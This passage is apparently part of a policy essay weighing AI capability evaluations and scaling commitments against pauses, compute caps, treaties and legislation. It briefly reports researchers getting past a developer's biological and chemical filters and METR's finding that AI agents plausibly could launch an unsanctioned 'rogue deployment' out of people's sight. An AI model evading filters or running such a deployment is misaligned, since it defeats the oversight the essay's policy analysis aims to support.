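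Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a testing law would cut the risk of catastrophe by 10% and has a 60% chance of passing, while a treaty halting AI development would cut the risk by 80% but has only a 5% chance. The expected reduction is 6% for the law and 4% for the treaty. The treaty would have the larger expected reduction if its chance of passing were above 7.5%. People who agree about how well each policy would work can therefore support different ones because their estimates of the chance of passing differ by a few percentage points, and nobody can measure those chances precisely.

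An advocate deciding how to spend a year needs to know how much the work would change each proposal's chance of adoption. Suppose a campaign could raise the law's chance from 60% to 61%, or the treaty's from 5% to 5.2%. The treaty campaign would then cut expected risk by 0.16 percentage points instead of 0.1, so it can be worth pursuing even for someone who expects the treaty to fail.

### The rival policies

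Critics don't all want the same alternative, and some of the alternatives would still need tests.

| Policy | What governments would do | Does it need capability evaluations? |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on computing power | Cap the computing power a company may use for training, or restrict new data centers | No, because officials can count chips and estimate the size of a training run |
| Immediate pause | Stop companies from training more capable models now | Not to begin, but probably to decide when to end |
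| Treaty-based pause | Agree with other countries to stop, either now or at a named point | Only if the treaty has a capability trigger |
| Licensing | Require permission before a company trains or releases a model | Usually, because officials need grounds for refusing |
| Liability | Make developers pay for harm their models cause | No, though a court may ask whether the developer tested carefully |
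| Mandatory audits | Require outsiders to inspect developers | Not to check honesty, but yes to judge how dangerous a model is |

Limits on computing power are the clearest alternative, because they would work even if every capability test failed. But they would treat a harmless large model like a dangerous one, and governments would have to keep tightening them as developers learned to get the same ability from less computing power. If the computing power needed fell by a factor of about 3.2 a year, for example, the limit would have to fall about tenfold every two years to keep the same ability out of reach.

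Supporters of a pause can still rely on tests. The campaign group PauseAI wants a global "Pause Button", and in *How AI Safety Evaluations & Benchmarks Can Aid in AI Governance* it proposes using the button when evaluations show that models are becoming dangerous. This proposal therefore depends on good precursor tests as much as any company framework does.

### The 2023 case for waiting

In 2023, many people who feared an AI catastrophe agreed that development might have to stop but disagreed about when. An essay in an online debate that year favored a conditional pause, in which regulators would make developers stop once a model crossed a threshold on standard tests. One suggested trigger was a model that could do 80% of the subtasks needed to replicate itself autonomously, with 80% reliability.

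The essay argued that waiting to pause would give safety researchers more powerful models to study. Evidence of danger would also become clearer, so a later pause might last longer. More people would support a later pause, since someone who doubted that current models were dangerous could still agree not to build one that clearly was. It would also be easier to enact because nobody would have to give up anything they were already doing. The essay conceded that an immediate pause was simpler to explain and harder to game.

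That year, Karnofsky also argued that conditional commitments could win over people who thought the risks remote. One reader replied that governments might have been willing to start with something stricter, so advocates were settling for too little before trying for more. Another pointed out that climate treaties can take a decade or more to negotiate. If countries began talks only after a model had failed its safety test, a few months' warning would be useless. They could negotiate the treaty in advance, but would then have to agree on the test as well as the halt.

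The essay was right that a condition would attract wide support. Anthropic and 11 other companies adopted frameworks, and several governments wrote laws around them. But a promise is easy to make when it requires nothing yet, and Anthropic dropped its promise to pause when the thresholds that would be expensive to comply with came closer. The number of companies that accepted a distant condition is therefore weak evidence of how many would accept the consequence.

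### The exchange in 2026

Habryka and Karnofsky returned to the subject in comments on Karnofsky's explanation of Anthropic's new policy. Habryka wrote that "if-then commitments are dead". By his account, no company or country had truly signed on to them, and the few that had tried something similar regretted it. He thought governments had shown more interest in direct regulation, meaning rules that affect companies immediately rather than only after a model crosses a threshold.

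His examples were the liability provisions in the California bill SB 1047 and the data center moratoriums that Senator Bernie Sanders and others have proposed. He also mentioned taxes on AI chips and extensive auditing. He would judge a regulation mainly by how much it slows the growth of AI capabilities now and how much easier it makes it to slow that growth later.

Karnofsky agreed that political will had fallen well short of what he had hoped, and that some of the founding hopes for company policies now looked untenable. But he saw the same events as "an even bigger update away from 'pause now' movements". He had seen almost no appetite for limiting the size of training runs. Governments had used the amount of computing power to decide which companies must report, a much weaker measure. By contrast, he thought testing for dangerous abilities and adding matching safeguards had changed how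 companies behave and shaped the laws that passed.

He also thought a global pause in 2023 would have been worse than one at roughly the point where the original company policies implied stopping. Researchers would have lost years of useful work with better models, and he believed the models of the time posed almost no catastrophic risk.

Habryka replied that he had never proposed a sudden halt in 2023 and wanted advocates to work for a gradual slowdown. If asked then, he would probably have said progress should stop at about the level of ability he now expects AI to reach in early 2027. The two men may therefore disagree more about how to prepare governments for a stop than about when it should happen.

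Karnofsky objected that Habryka was comparing one specific kind of policy with a whole category. He suggested comparing laws based on company frameworks with laws explicitly meant to slow AI, and thought the frameworks had clearly done better. He also thought that, as broad categories, testing and transparency had advanced more than direct regulation, though he allowed that people could classify some of the progress differently.

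How Habryka and Karnofsky classify the EU's AI Act strongly affects their views on what governments would adopt. Habryka counts it as direct regulation because every frontier developer has duties as soon as it takes effect. Karnofsky counts its code of practice as a success for frameworks because those duties include testing models and reducing the risks. Both descriptions are accurate. The Act is good evidence that governments will impose immediate duties on developers, but not that they will cap training.

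### What California, New York and Brussels require

The laws in force mostly support Karnofsky's prediction about what governments would accept. California's SB 53, passed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains that legislators may lock in rules that don't work if they act too early, but people may get hurt if they wait too long. Under SB 53, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies check their claims. Legislators can then use what they learn to write better rules. New York, with its RAISE Act, and Illinois have followed a similar approach.

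California also provides the nearest thing to a direct comparison. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which included liability provisions, but the governor vetoed it. A year later he signed SB 53, which relies on disclosure. Habryka can fairly cite SB 1047 as evidence that legislators would support direct regulation, since a majority in both houses voted for it. But the bill combined direct regulation with testing, which was part of the safety protocols it required developers to write and follow.

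The EU's code of practice goes further. Developers can follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act, and PauseAI reports that most frontier companies have signed it, with Meta and Apple among the exceptions. The code calls for state-of-the-art evaluations and commits developers to proceed with a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. One reader of Karnofsky's post cited this passage to dispute his remark that no regulation had come close to requiring a pause.

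As written, the passage is an if-then commitment backed by law, which counts against Habryka's claim that no country had adopted one. But much of its effect depends on who decides what "acceptable" means. The developer decides first, using a framework it has written, and regulators would have to show that the decision was wrong.

SB 53 has a similar weakness because a law that makes companies keep their own promises can't provide more protection than they choose to promise. When Anthropic removed its promise to pause, for example, it also changed what following its framework would require.

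### From the June order to the Accord

The US federal government has returned to testing after abandoning it. A 2023 order by President Biden required AI companies to report their models' safety test results to officials. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, according to CGTN (2026), the Chinese state broadcaster. In May 2026, David Sacks, who had advised Trump on AI, was still calling unnecessary regulation "the biggest threat to innovation in America". But on June 2 Trump signed a new order on testing.

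The order sets up a classified benchmark of hacking ability. If a participating developer's model scores above the government's threshold, the developer gives officials access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to an early group of "trusted partners". The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centers, which don't depend on developers for money, assess the standards.

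*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that officials finished the testing framework by its August deadline, but companies may decline to take part. The government's only binding action that summer came ten days after the order, when it used its existing export-control powers to force Anthropic to withdraw two models.

In September, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed to form internal safety teams, hire outside auditors and announce plans for technical controls by December 31. Minimum standards for those controls are due by January 31. But the pledges are still voluntary,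 and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

When the administration wanted to act on AI, it chose tests and audits rather than a cap on computing power, even though it disliked regulation and had canceled its predecessor's testing rules. Defenders can take some encouragement from that. Critics can answer that the order, the framework and the Accord all leave companies free to refuse. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House has been weighing whether to give the Accord legal force. Until it does, the Accord is better evidence of what companies will agree to than of what the government is willing to impose.

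### The bills in Congress

Congress has been considering similar measures. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In July, the two representatives and others introduced the FRONTIER Act. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a separate bill drawn from the broader Great American AI Act.

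The FRONTIER Act would require risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that vary by developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Its sponsors want one national standard instead of many state ones. Even this approach has moved slowly, and Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

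Anthropic had its own draft bill, which Politico published in October. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the draft would let the government block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and involve more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model.

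Outside evaluators would register with Commerce and could take payment from the companies they checked, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. They would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours. But to block the model, Commerce would then need to make its own detailed case in court, and the court wouldn't have to defer to the department or the evaluator. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, writes that the judge would also have to consider how a block would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

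Such a standard would be very hard to meet in the grey zone. If Anthropic's own researchers spent nine months without finding compelling evidence of high biological risk, Commerce would struggle to prove an imminent risk in court. The draft would therefore give evaluators a large role but make it difficult for the government to act on their findings.

Hashim considers the FRONTIER Act stronger than Anthropic's draft, partly because it would license evaluators. Without licensing, Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI expects auditors to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Both bills would override state laws such as SB 53 and RAISE. Anthropic's draft would also stop state courts and legislatures from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, and would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as safe.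 Hashim says the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and automated AI research.

Anthropic said it would rewrite the section of its draft bill on state laws. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the draft didn't include everything the company wants in law, and that some of its chief executive's ideas about pacing AI development were too new to write into a bill. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replies that a company circulating a bill is showing lawmakers what it would settle for. That seems right about how lobbying works, although an early draft can still improve.

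Neither bill would cap training or start a pause, which is further evidence for Karnofsky's view of what legislators will consider. But the bills give little support to the idea that legislators will attach automatic consequences to test results. The options with momentum in Washington are mainly disclosure and audits, and even the power to stop a model is disputed.

This record can't show what would have happened if advocates had worked harder for direct limits. If most of the effort went into frameworks, legislators would naturally have heard more about them. Karnofsky would have a stronger case if both approaches had received similar support and only one had succeeded.

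### What the public wants

Polls suggest that the public would welcome stronger measures. Far more Americans want AI development slowed down than sped up, and this is true of both Republicans and Democrats.

Such findings make Habryka's strategy look more promising, since legislators would not have to persuade the public that AI is moving too quickly. But answers to a question about the pace of AI don't show which policy people would choose or what they would give up for it. Someone who wants AI to slow down might want a moratorium on data centers, better safety tests or protection for jobs. Some would probably change their minds if they heard that slowing down might let China move ahead.

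Public support doesn't reliably produce laws. Large majorities of Americans have long favored background checks on all gun sales, but Congress has not required them. Politicians have more reason to respond to a minority that votes based on an issue than to a majority that only expresses its view in polls. So to predict legislation, it would help to know how many people would change their vote over AI, and whether they would still support a particular limit after hearing the case against it.

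The 2023 essay gives another reason to be wary of public pressure. It might make companies and governments choose measures that look good over measures that work, as when people replace plastic bags with paper ones, and it might turn a technical issue into a partisan one that nobody can legislate on. The agreement between supporters of the two parties suggests that the partisan split hasn't happened yet. The worry about appearances is harder to dismiss, because six companies can hire auditors by the end of December and receive credit long before anyone knows whether the audits are any good.

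Events may have influenced politicians more than opinion did. Hashim argues that AI safety became much more prominent after a summer in which AI agents caused real incidents and employees warned of disaster. If so, the companies' published test scores may have mattered less than the damage from the attack on Hugging Face.

### Whether testing displaces stronger rules

Critics argue that testing is weak and, more seriously, that it makes governments less likely to adopt something better.

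The simplest objection to testing is that it uses up people and money. Habryka estimates that about 60% of the AI safety field's talent and funding went into plans based on evaluations and if-then commitments. One reply was that he overlooked the work on understanding and reducing misalignment, and that METR and Apollo had moved away from this strategy at least a year earlier. Karnofsky said that interest in evaluations came before if-then commitments and had other purposes, and that most people in AI safety work on neither.

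METR's founder, Beth Barnes, added that only two or three of its current employees had worked full-time on technical AI safety before joining. Another reader listed more than a dozen who had been involved in the field in some way. Both could be right, because the list included grantmakers, students and people with part-time projects, while Barnes counted only full-time technical work. Habryka said he had never meant to count only technical staff, since he thought people who could run organizations or make a public case were more valuable.

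Habryka first suggested that most safety work at Anthropic centered on its scaling policy, but later lowered his estimate to roughly 15% to 20%. He believes that nearly half of all safety talent works at Anthropic. If his 60% applies to everyone else, the share for the whole field would be about 40%. That would still be a lot, but these figures are one person's guesses, and nobody has published a proper count.

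A count wouldn't settle whether testing displaced direct advocacy, because it wouldn't show whether the people who went into testing would otherwise have tried to persuade governments. Many of them are engineers and researchers who might have joined an AI company or done other technical work instead. Money is easier to redirect, so the argument that testing displaced advocacy is stronger for funding than for staff.

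Testing could also delay action by encouraging governments to wait for proof. Stephen Casper and two co-authors compare this to the 1960s tobacco debate, when companies resisted regulation by insisting on more evidence that smoking was harmful. AI companies could do the same while their models stay in the grey zone. A government that waited for compelling evidence of biological risk would have done nothing after the inconclusive laboratory trial, and might not act after the next one either.

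Casper and his co-authors still think governments should look for evidence. They want early regulation to make companies disclose more and help outsiders study the risks, so that an industry can't profit from ignorance it helped to create. On this view, SB 53 is a good first law as long as legislators don't treat it as a reason to postpone further legislation.

People can also mistake weak rules for sufficient ones. One critic of company frameworks wrote in 2023 that the frameworks would not be an improvement if people mistook them for real progress. The federal bills could block stronger rules directly by overriding state law. Hashim fears that Anthropic's bill would end the opportunity for stronger regulation just as the risks are growing. If Congress preempts SB 53 and RAISE and then fails to update its own law, tests and audits will have displaced other regulation, though more because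 of the preemption clause than the tests themselves.

In the opening example, the testing law cuts risk by 10% and the treaty cuts it by 80%. Passing the law would do more harm than good only if it lowered the treaty's chance by more than about 12.5 percentage points, since 12.5% of 80% is 10%. Someone who gives the treaty a 5% chance can ignore displacement, because that chance can't fall by 12.5 points, but someone who gives it a 30% chance can't ignore it. Displacement also matters to someone who thinks the law would cut risk by only 1%, because a drop of 1.25 points would then cancel the benefit.

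Defenders think testing instead prepares governments for stronger rules. Karnofsky has observed that legislators are much more willing to require something companies already do, because they can see it doesn't cripple the industry. The frameworks fit this pattern. Companies adopted them first and, as GovAI notes, lawmakers then built on them.

Shared tests could also help countries agree. PauseAI points out that Britain, the EU, the United States and China are all working on evaluations. It argues that using the same benchmarks and red lines would bring them closer to a global treaty. Negotiators need a common way to tell whether a country has crossed a red line. But the American benchmark of hacking ability is classified, so other countries can't check it, and a government may not trust a test that its rival designed.

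So far, testing has helped bring about laws that require more testing, along with reports and audits, but not yet a law that limits how capable a model may become. Defenders can say that three years is a short time and that disclosure usually comes before stronger regulation, while critics can say that companies accept disclosure because it lets them keep building. The record fits both accounts, since they differ mainly about what happens next.

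### A limit, and the reasons for it

The strongest evidence for Habryka's position would be a government limiting its own companies' training because it feared a catastrophe, without waiting for a model to fail a test. A state ban on new data centers because of electricity bills might slow AI progress, which Habryka would welcome, but it wouldn't show that legislators respond to arguments about catastrophic risk. American export controls on advanced chips, in place since 2022, are also weak evidence. They restrict computing power without any test of what a model can do, but they apply to foreign buyers, and rivalry with China explains them well enough.

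Karnofsky and other defenders need an example of a government adopting a binding limit because of an evaluation. Officials would have to cite a result that outsiders could examine, apply the limit to every developer with a comparable model, and state the conditions for lifting it. Even then, a recent incident might have persuaded them more than the evaluation did. The clearest example would be a limit adopted after an alarming result but before anyone was harmed.

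If Congress passes a weak law, it should become easier to judge whether such laws displace stronger ones. Members who voted for it might later use auditors' findings to argue for a power to stop dangerous models, or they might tell supporters of a stronger bill that Congress has already dealt with the problem. Comparing states would be less informative, because California and New York were already more interested in regulating AI than other states.

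The Accord may give an earlier indication. Its signatories are supposed to have minimum standards by the end of January 2027, and the auditors should be at work by then. If an auditor reports that a company has missed its own standard and the White House responds by making the pledges compulsory, critics will have to admit that a voluntary measure led to a stronger one. If companies instead cite the Accord when lobbying against the FRONTIER Act, defenders will have to take the displacement argument much more seriously.

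## How the answers combine, and who has changed position

How much each of these questions matters depends on the answers to the others. Someone who expects only two months' warning has little reason to care whether measurement will mature, because a test that takes two years to develop will arrive too late. That person should care more about precautions that are already in place when a dangerous model appears.

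Someone who distrusts developers may still want better tests, but think they protect people only if the results have legal force, since a company that would ignore a rough result can also ignore a precise one. Someone else can have a very low opinion of evaluation-centered governance and still support it because they think governments will adopt nothing else.

### Four chances multiplied

A simple model with invented numbers shows how the answers interact. It multiplies the chances of the first four premises of the defenders' case: warning (w), detection (d), truthful reporting (r) and action (a). If each chance assumes that the earlier steps went well, the chance of all four is

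w × d × r × a.

| | w | d | r | a | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defender | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.40 |
| Critic | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.03 |
| Critic, if detection were better | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Critic, if action were likelier | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.11 |

The defender's total is about 13 times the critic's. Their differences over warning, detection and reporting together account for a factor of 3.8, and their difference over action for a factor of 3.5. Agreeing on action alone would therefore narrow the gap almost as much as agreeing on the other three.

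Even perfect detection would raise the critic's total only to 6%, because most of the alarming results would still lead to no action. Oliver Habryka made a similar point in his 2023 dialogue with Ryan Greenblatt. He was confident that plenty of evidence of misaligned AI would appear within a few years. He mainly wanted to know what people would do when they had it, and found that they often had no answer.

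Some defenders were more optimistic in 2023 than the defender in the table. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that sufficiently good company policies could dramatically reduce risk. Greenblatt agreed with most of that post but doubted that the policies would cut risk tenfold. He thought a fivefold cut might be "pretty doable". A fivefold cut means averting 80% of the harm, which in the model requires each of four equally reliable steps to work about 95% of the time. Both men were talking about good policies, and the actual ones might be worse. Christiano also said that voluntary policies were no substitute for regulation.

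### Adding an alternative

Suppose the treaty from the earlier example, which would cut the risk by 80%, has a 10% chance of adoption. Its expected reduction in risk is then 8%, compared with 3% for evaluations, so the critic prefers the treaty. Better detection would raise the figure for evaluations only to 5%, which wouldn't change the critic's mind. A higher chance of action would raise it to about 11%, which would, so the chance of action is a crux for this critic.

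The defender is harder to persuade. If the defender accepted the critic's 0.2 for action, evaluations would still be worth about 12%, more than the treaty. To prefer the treaty, the defender would have to accept the critic's answers on action and at least one other step. The defender could also change sides by deciding that the treaty was more likely than not to be adopted.

The treaty's chance of adoption determines which questions are cruxes. If that chance were 5%, the treaty would have a 4% chance of averting the harm, and better detection alone would win the critic over. At 15%, the treaty's chance of averting the harm would rise to 12%, and no single concession to the defender's view of evaluations would be enough. If no alternative could be adopted, even a policy with a 3% chance of averting the harm would be the best available.

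People can pursue both policies unless the two compete for money or attention, or one displaces the other.

### What the model leaves out

Multiplying the chances of each step is correct only if each chance assumes the earlier steps succeeded, and people often estimate them separately. Suppose a developer is equally likely to be careful or careless, and that a careful developer manages each of four steps 90% of the time and a careless one 10%. The average for each step is 50%, and multiplying the averages gives a 6% chance of managing all four. The real chance is about 33%, because a developer who manages one step is likely to be careful and so to manage the others. The higher figure helps the defender's case, but nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the developer is careful.

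The steps can also work against each other, because early warnings tend to be ambiguous and clear ones tend to come late. To illustrate this grey zone with numbers, suppose half of dangers give early signs that leave a 90% chance of enough time but only a 10% chance that anyone acts, while the other half have those chances reversed. Multiplying the averages (50% each) gives 25%, but the true chance of having both time and action is 9%.

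Making action more certain can make reporting less honest. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky describes "an enormous amount of pressure" at Anthropic to conclude that models lacked the capabilities that would have required a pause, though he doesn't think this led the company to make unreasonable decisions. If a strict rule raised the critic's chance of action from 0.2 to 0.7 but halved the chance of an honest report, the total would be about 5%, instead of the 11% it would be if honesty were unaffected. A rule with severe consequences therefore needs outside auditors more than a lenient one does.

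The model also treats action as either complete or useless, but real safeguards usually fall somewhere in between. Habryka argued in the comments on Karnofsky's post that a serious attacker could get past Anthropic's defenses in about ten hours. Another commenter pointed out that Habryka's example involved a chemical weapon, which those defenses did not cover at the time, and a member of the team behind the example confirmed this. The team had later found a way past the biological filters too, but that took around 40 hours, and the flaw was patched after they reported it. Habryka acknowledged that he might have been wrong. A defense that takes an attacker 40 hours to get past, and may then improve, has some value.

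The same person's numbers can also differ from one danger to another. Someone might give high chances for biological misuse and low ones for a model that escapes control during training, and so be a defender on the first danger and a critic on the second.

### Where the main positions split

| | What tests can show | Whether companies will hold back | What governments might adopt | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
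| Barnett and Thiergart | That an ability is present, but not that it is absent | Barely discussed | Barely discussed | Halt unless outside experts accept the developer's justification |
| Habryka | Too little, once billions of dollars depend on passing | No | Measures that slow AI directly | Campaign for those measures now |
| Casper and his co-authors | A good deal, with enough access | Outsiders usually can't tell | Disclosure first, then stronger rules | Make companies respond formally to findings |
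| Karnofsky | Less than he once expected | They will add safeguards, but won't pause for long | Mostly what companies already do | Set achievable goals and publish risk reports |
| Beth Barnes of METR | Something, alongside other evidence | Her plan doesn't depend on it | Perhaps more in future | Keep the world informed |

Habryka and Karnofsky agree more than the tone of their exchange suggests. Both think Anthropic was right to abandon its old policy and that companies won't pause for long on their own. They mainly disagree about what governments would adopt instead, so better evidence about tests would do little to help them agree.

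Karnofsky and a forum user called aysja agree that nobody can yet measure the risk well, but disagree about what a company should do as a result. According to aysja, the uncertainty calls for more caution because it makes it hard for any company to act safely, yet Anthropic responded by removing its red lines. Karnofsky answered that a flexible policy isn't necessarily more reckless than a strict one, and that the new policy puts Anthropic in a better position to reduce risk worldwide. They differ on whether it is worse to go ahead with a dangerous model or to stop for a harmless one.

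Barnett and Thiergart also partly agree with METR's Ajeya Cotra. All three want developers to show the public the basis for their safety claims, and they doubt that anyone can reliably assess whether a powerful system would escape control. They disagree about whether a developer should have to stop until someone can.

### Who has changed their mind

Karnofsky describes his change of position in the most detail. He now thinks METR's 2023 introduction to company policies, which he helped with, "overestimated how well capability evaluations would inform the world". He says it may also have underestimated the grey zone, or overestimated policymakers' willingness to treat AI as dangerous until proven safe. For the first two points, he cites Anthropic's experience with biological risk, where a large trial gave no clear answer.

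On the third, he blames the timing. The policies appeared when the prospects for strict regulation were near their peak. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and other prominent researchers had recently begun to warn of catastrophe, and Britain was about to host a summit on AI safety. Anyone who extended that trend to 2026 would have expected much more regulation than there is.

Working at Anthropic also changed his mind about commitments. He used to think that companies would compete to write the strictest policy, and that the text would improve their behavior. He now thinks that committed employees at some companies do good things in the spirit of a policy, and that other companies feel pressure to match what they can see. He also understands better how hard it is to protect model weights from the strongest attackers. He began pushing for a new policy in February 2025, a year before Anthropic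 adopted it, so the change wasn't a sudden response to a single bad test or lost vote.

Evan Hubinger made an influential early case for responsible scaling policies (RSPs). His *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023) welcomed campaigning for a pause but complained that it lacked a coherent policy. He argued that good scaling policies were a concrete proposal and basically a necessary first step. In 2026 he wrote that people should "downweight" this case. He said that it had always depended on governments turning the policies into regulation, and that this had become extremely unlikely.

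Hubinger presumably means laws that would force a company to stop, since several governments have already built laws on company frameworks. According to Mowshowitz, Hubinger once saw a substantial chance that Anthropic's commitments would make it pause, and Habryka set up a prediction market on the question. By April 2026 the market probability was near zero.

A third change came in a 2026 reply to Habryka on Karnofsky's post, where the writer said, "I think your perspective on RSPs aged better than mine." The writer links to a post containing both people's views, which suggests that he is Greenblatt, Habryka's partner in the 2023 dialogue. Greenblatt had already shifted somewhat in a comment on *What's up with RSPs*, where he said that he roughly stood by his argument but felt more cynical, partly because of events and partly because he had been trying to make the optimistic case. The 2026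 concession is limited to how well the two sets of opinions held up, and the writer still disagrees with significant parts of Habryka's current argument. He promised to explain later how he had been wrong.

In the dialogue, Greenblatt thought there was perhaps a 60% chance that Anthropic would work out its tests and some specific safeguards for level four within two years, provided it hadn't reached level three by then. Habryka roughly agreed with the number but worried that in the other 40% of cases, Anthropic would have received credit for a promise it never filled in, and too many safety researchers would be too dependent on AI companies to object. Anthropic activated level three in under two years, so the forecast no longer applied. But Karnofsky wrote in 2026 that the old policy had never said much about level four, which is what Habryka had feared.

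Others changed their minds because of politics. Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, said the company had misjudged what the policy and coordination environment would be like by 2026. The researcher known as davidad said voluntary slowdowns had made sense in 2024 as small steps toward an international agreement, but that such an agreement was no longer plausible. He now thinks racing gives most people alive today the best chance of a good outcome. Bowman endorsed davidad's point about voluntary slowdowns but did not explicitly endorse the one about racing.

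Habryka's main view has changed little, but his timeline has changed. He now expects AI to reach the level at which he wanted progress to stop in early 2027, whereas two years earlier he would have said it was more than three years away.

People who say they were right all along deserve credit only for predictions that others can check. When Anthropic changed its policy, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of AI companies who co-founded MIRI, asked people to notice that he had been right to call the old policy empty. A reader of Mowshowitz's post was willing to acknowledge this, but first wanted to see where Yudkowsky had said it in advance. Habryka's doubts are easier to credit because he published them in 2023, next to the opposing view.

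### Opposite lessons from the same events

Habryka and Karnofsky drew different lessons from the same three years. Habryka concluded that conditional commitments had failed, and Karnofsky concluded that campaigns for an immediate pause had done even worse.

Under the model, both responses can make sense. The defender values evaluations at 40% and the treaty at 8%, a ratio of five to one. If events lower the chance of action to 20% and the treaty's chance of adoption to 2%, evaluations fall to about 12% and the treaty to 1.6%, so the ratio rises to about seven to one. The defender is then more pessimistic about both policies and more convinced that evaluations are the better one, which is roughly Karnofsky's position.

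Someone who shares the critic's doubts about warning, detection and reporting but started with a 0.7 chance of action would have slightly preferred evaluations, at 11% to 8%. If that chance falls to 0.2 and the treaty's prospects stay the same, that person would prefer the treaty, at 8% to 3%. Habryka never preferred evaluations, but he thinks political support for slowing AI is about where he expected in 2023, or slightly better, so he had no reason to lower his estimate for the alternative. The events both men cite are mostly evidence about whether companies will act, but their disagreement depends on the alternative's chances.

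### What METR says it is for

METR has moved away from conditional commitments without renouncing them. The forum version of *Responsible Scaling Policies*, published when METR was still named ARC Evals, called such commitments "one of the most promising paths forward" for reducing the risk of catastrophe. The version on METR's website, *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), is more reserved. It expects widespread adoption of good policies to reduce risk significantly, but calls voluntary commitments insufficient and the policies a first step. METR now describes conditional commitments as an approach that it "previously" prototyped and that many developers have since adopted.

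Barnes set out METR's aims in the discussion of Karnofsky's post, after Habryka said he was confused about how METR's work was supposed to help. The main aim is to keep an AI catastrophe from taking the world by surprise. METR tries to assess how dangerous current and near-future systems are, and to remain able to do so as they change. It wants to be "boring and neutral and straightforward", and to explain rather than persuade.

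She described several ways this could be useful. If politicians became much more willing to act, METR could help them act sensibly. It could also find problems with safety measures that a company had missed, and make it more likely that people hear about a serious incident and analyze it well. She said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that the gap between what companies have internally and what outsiders have meaningfully overseen shouldn't grow arbitrarily large.

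Barnes believes these aims have been much the same since METR began, but she thinks she may once have emphasized conditional commitments more. The 2023 posts suggest that she did, or at least that METR did. Mowshowitz expects the world to be surprised despite METR's efforts.

METR's recent work fits the aims she described. METR studied AI agents inside four companies and concluded, according to its *Progress Report* (2026), that the agents plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without people knowing. In the model, work like this improves detection and reporting. If it made both perfect, the critic's total would rise from 3% to 10%, about as much as it would if action became more likely. The rest would still depend on how much warning there was and on whether anyone who read the findings could make a company change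 course.
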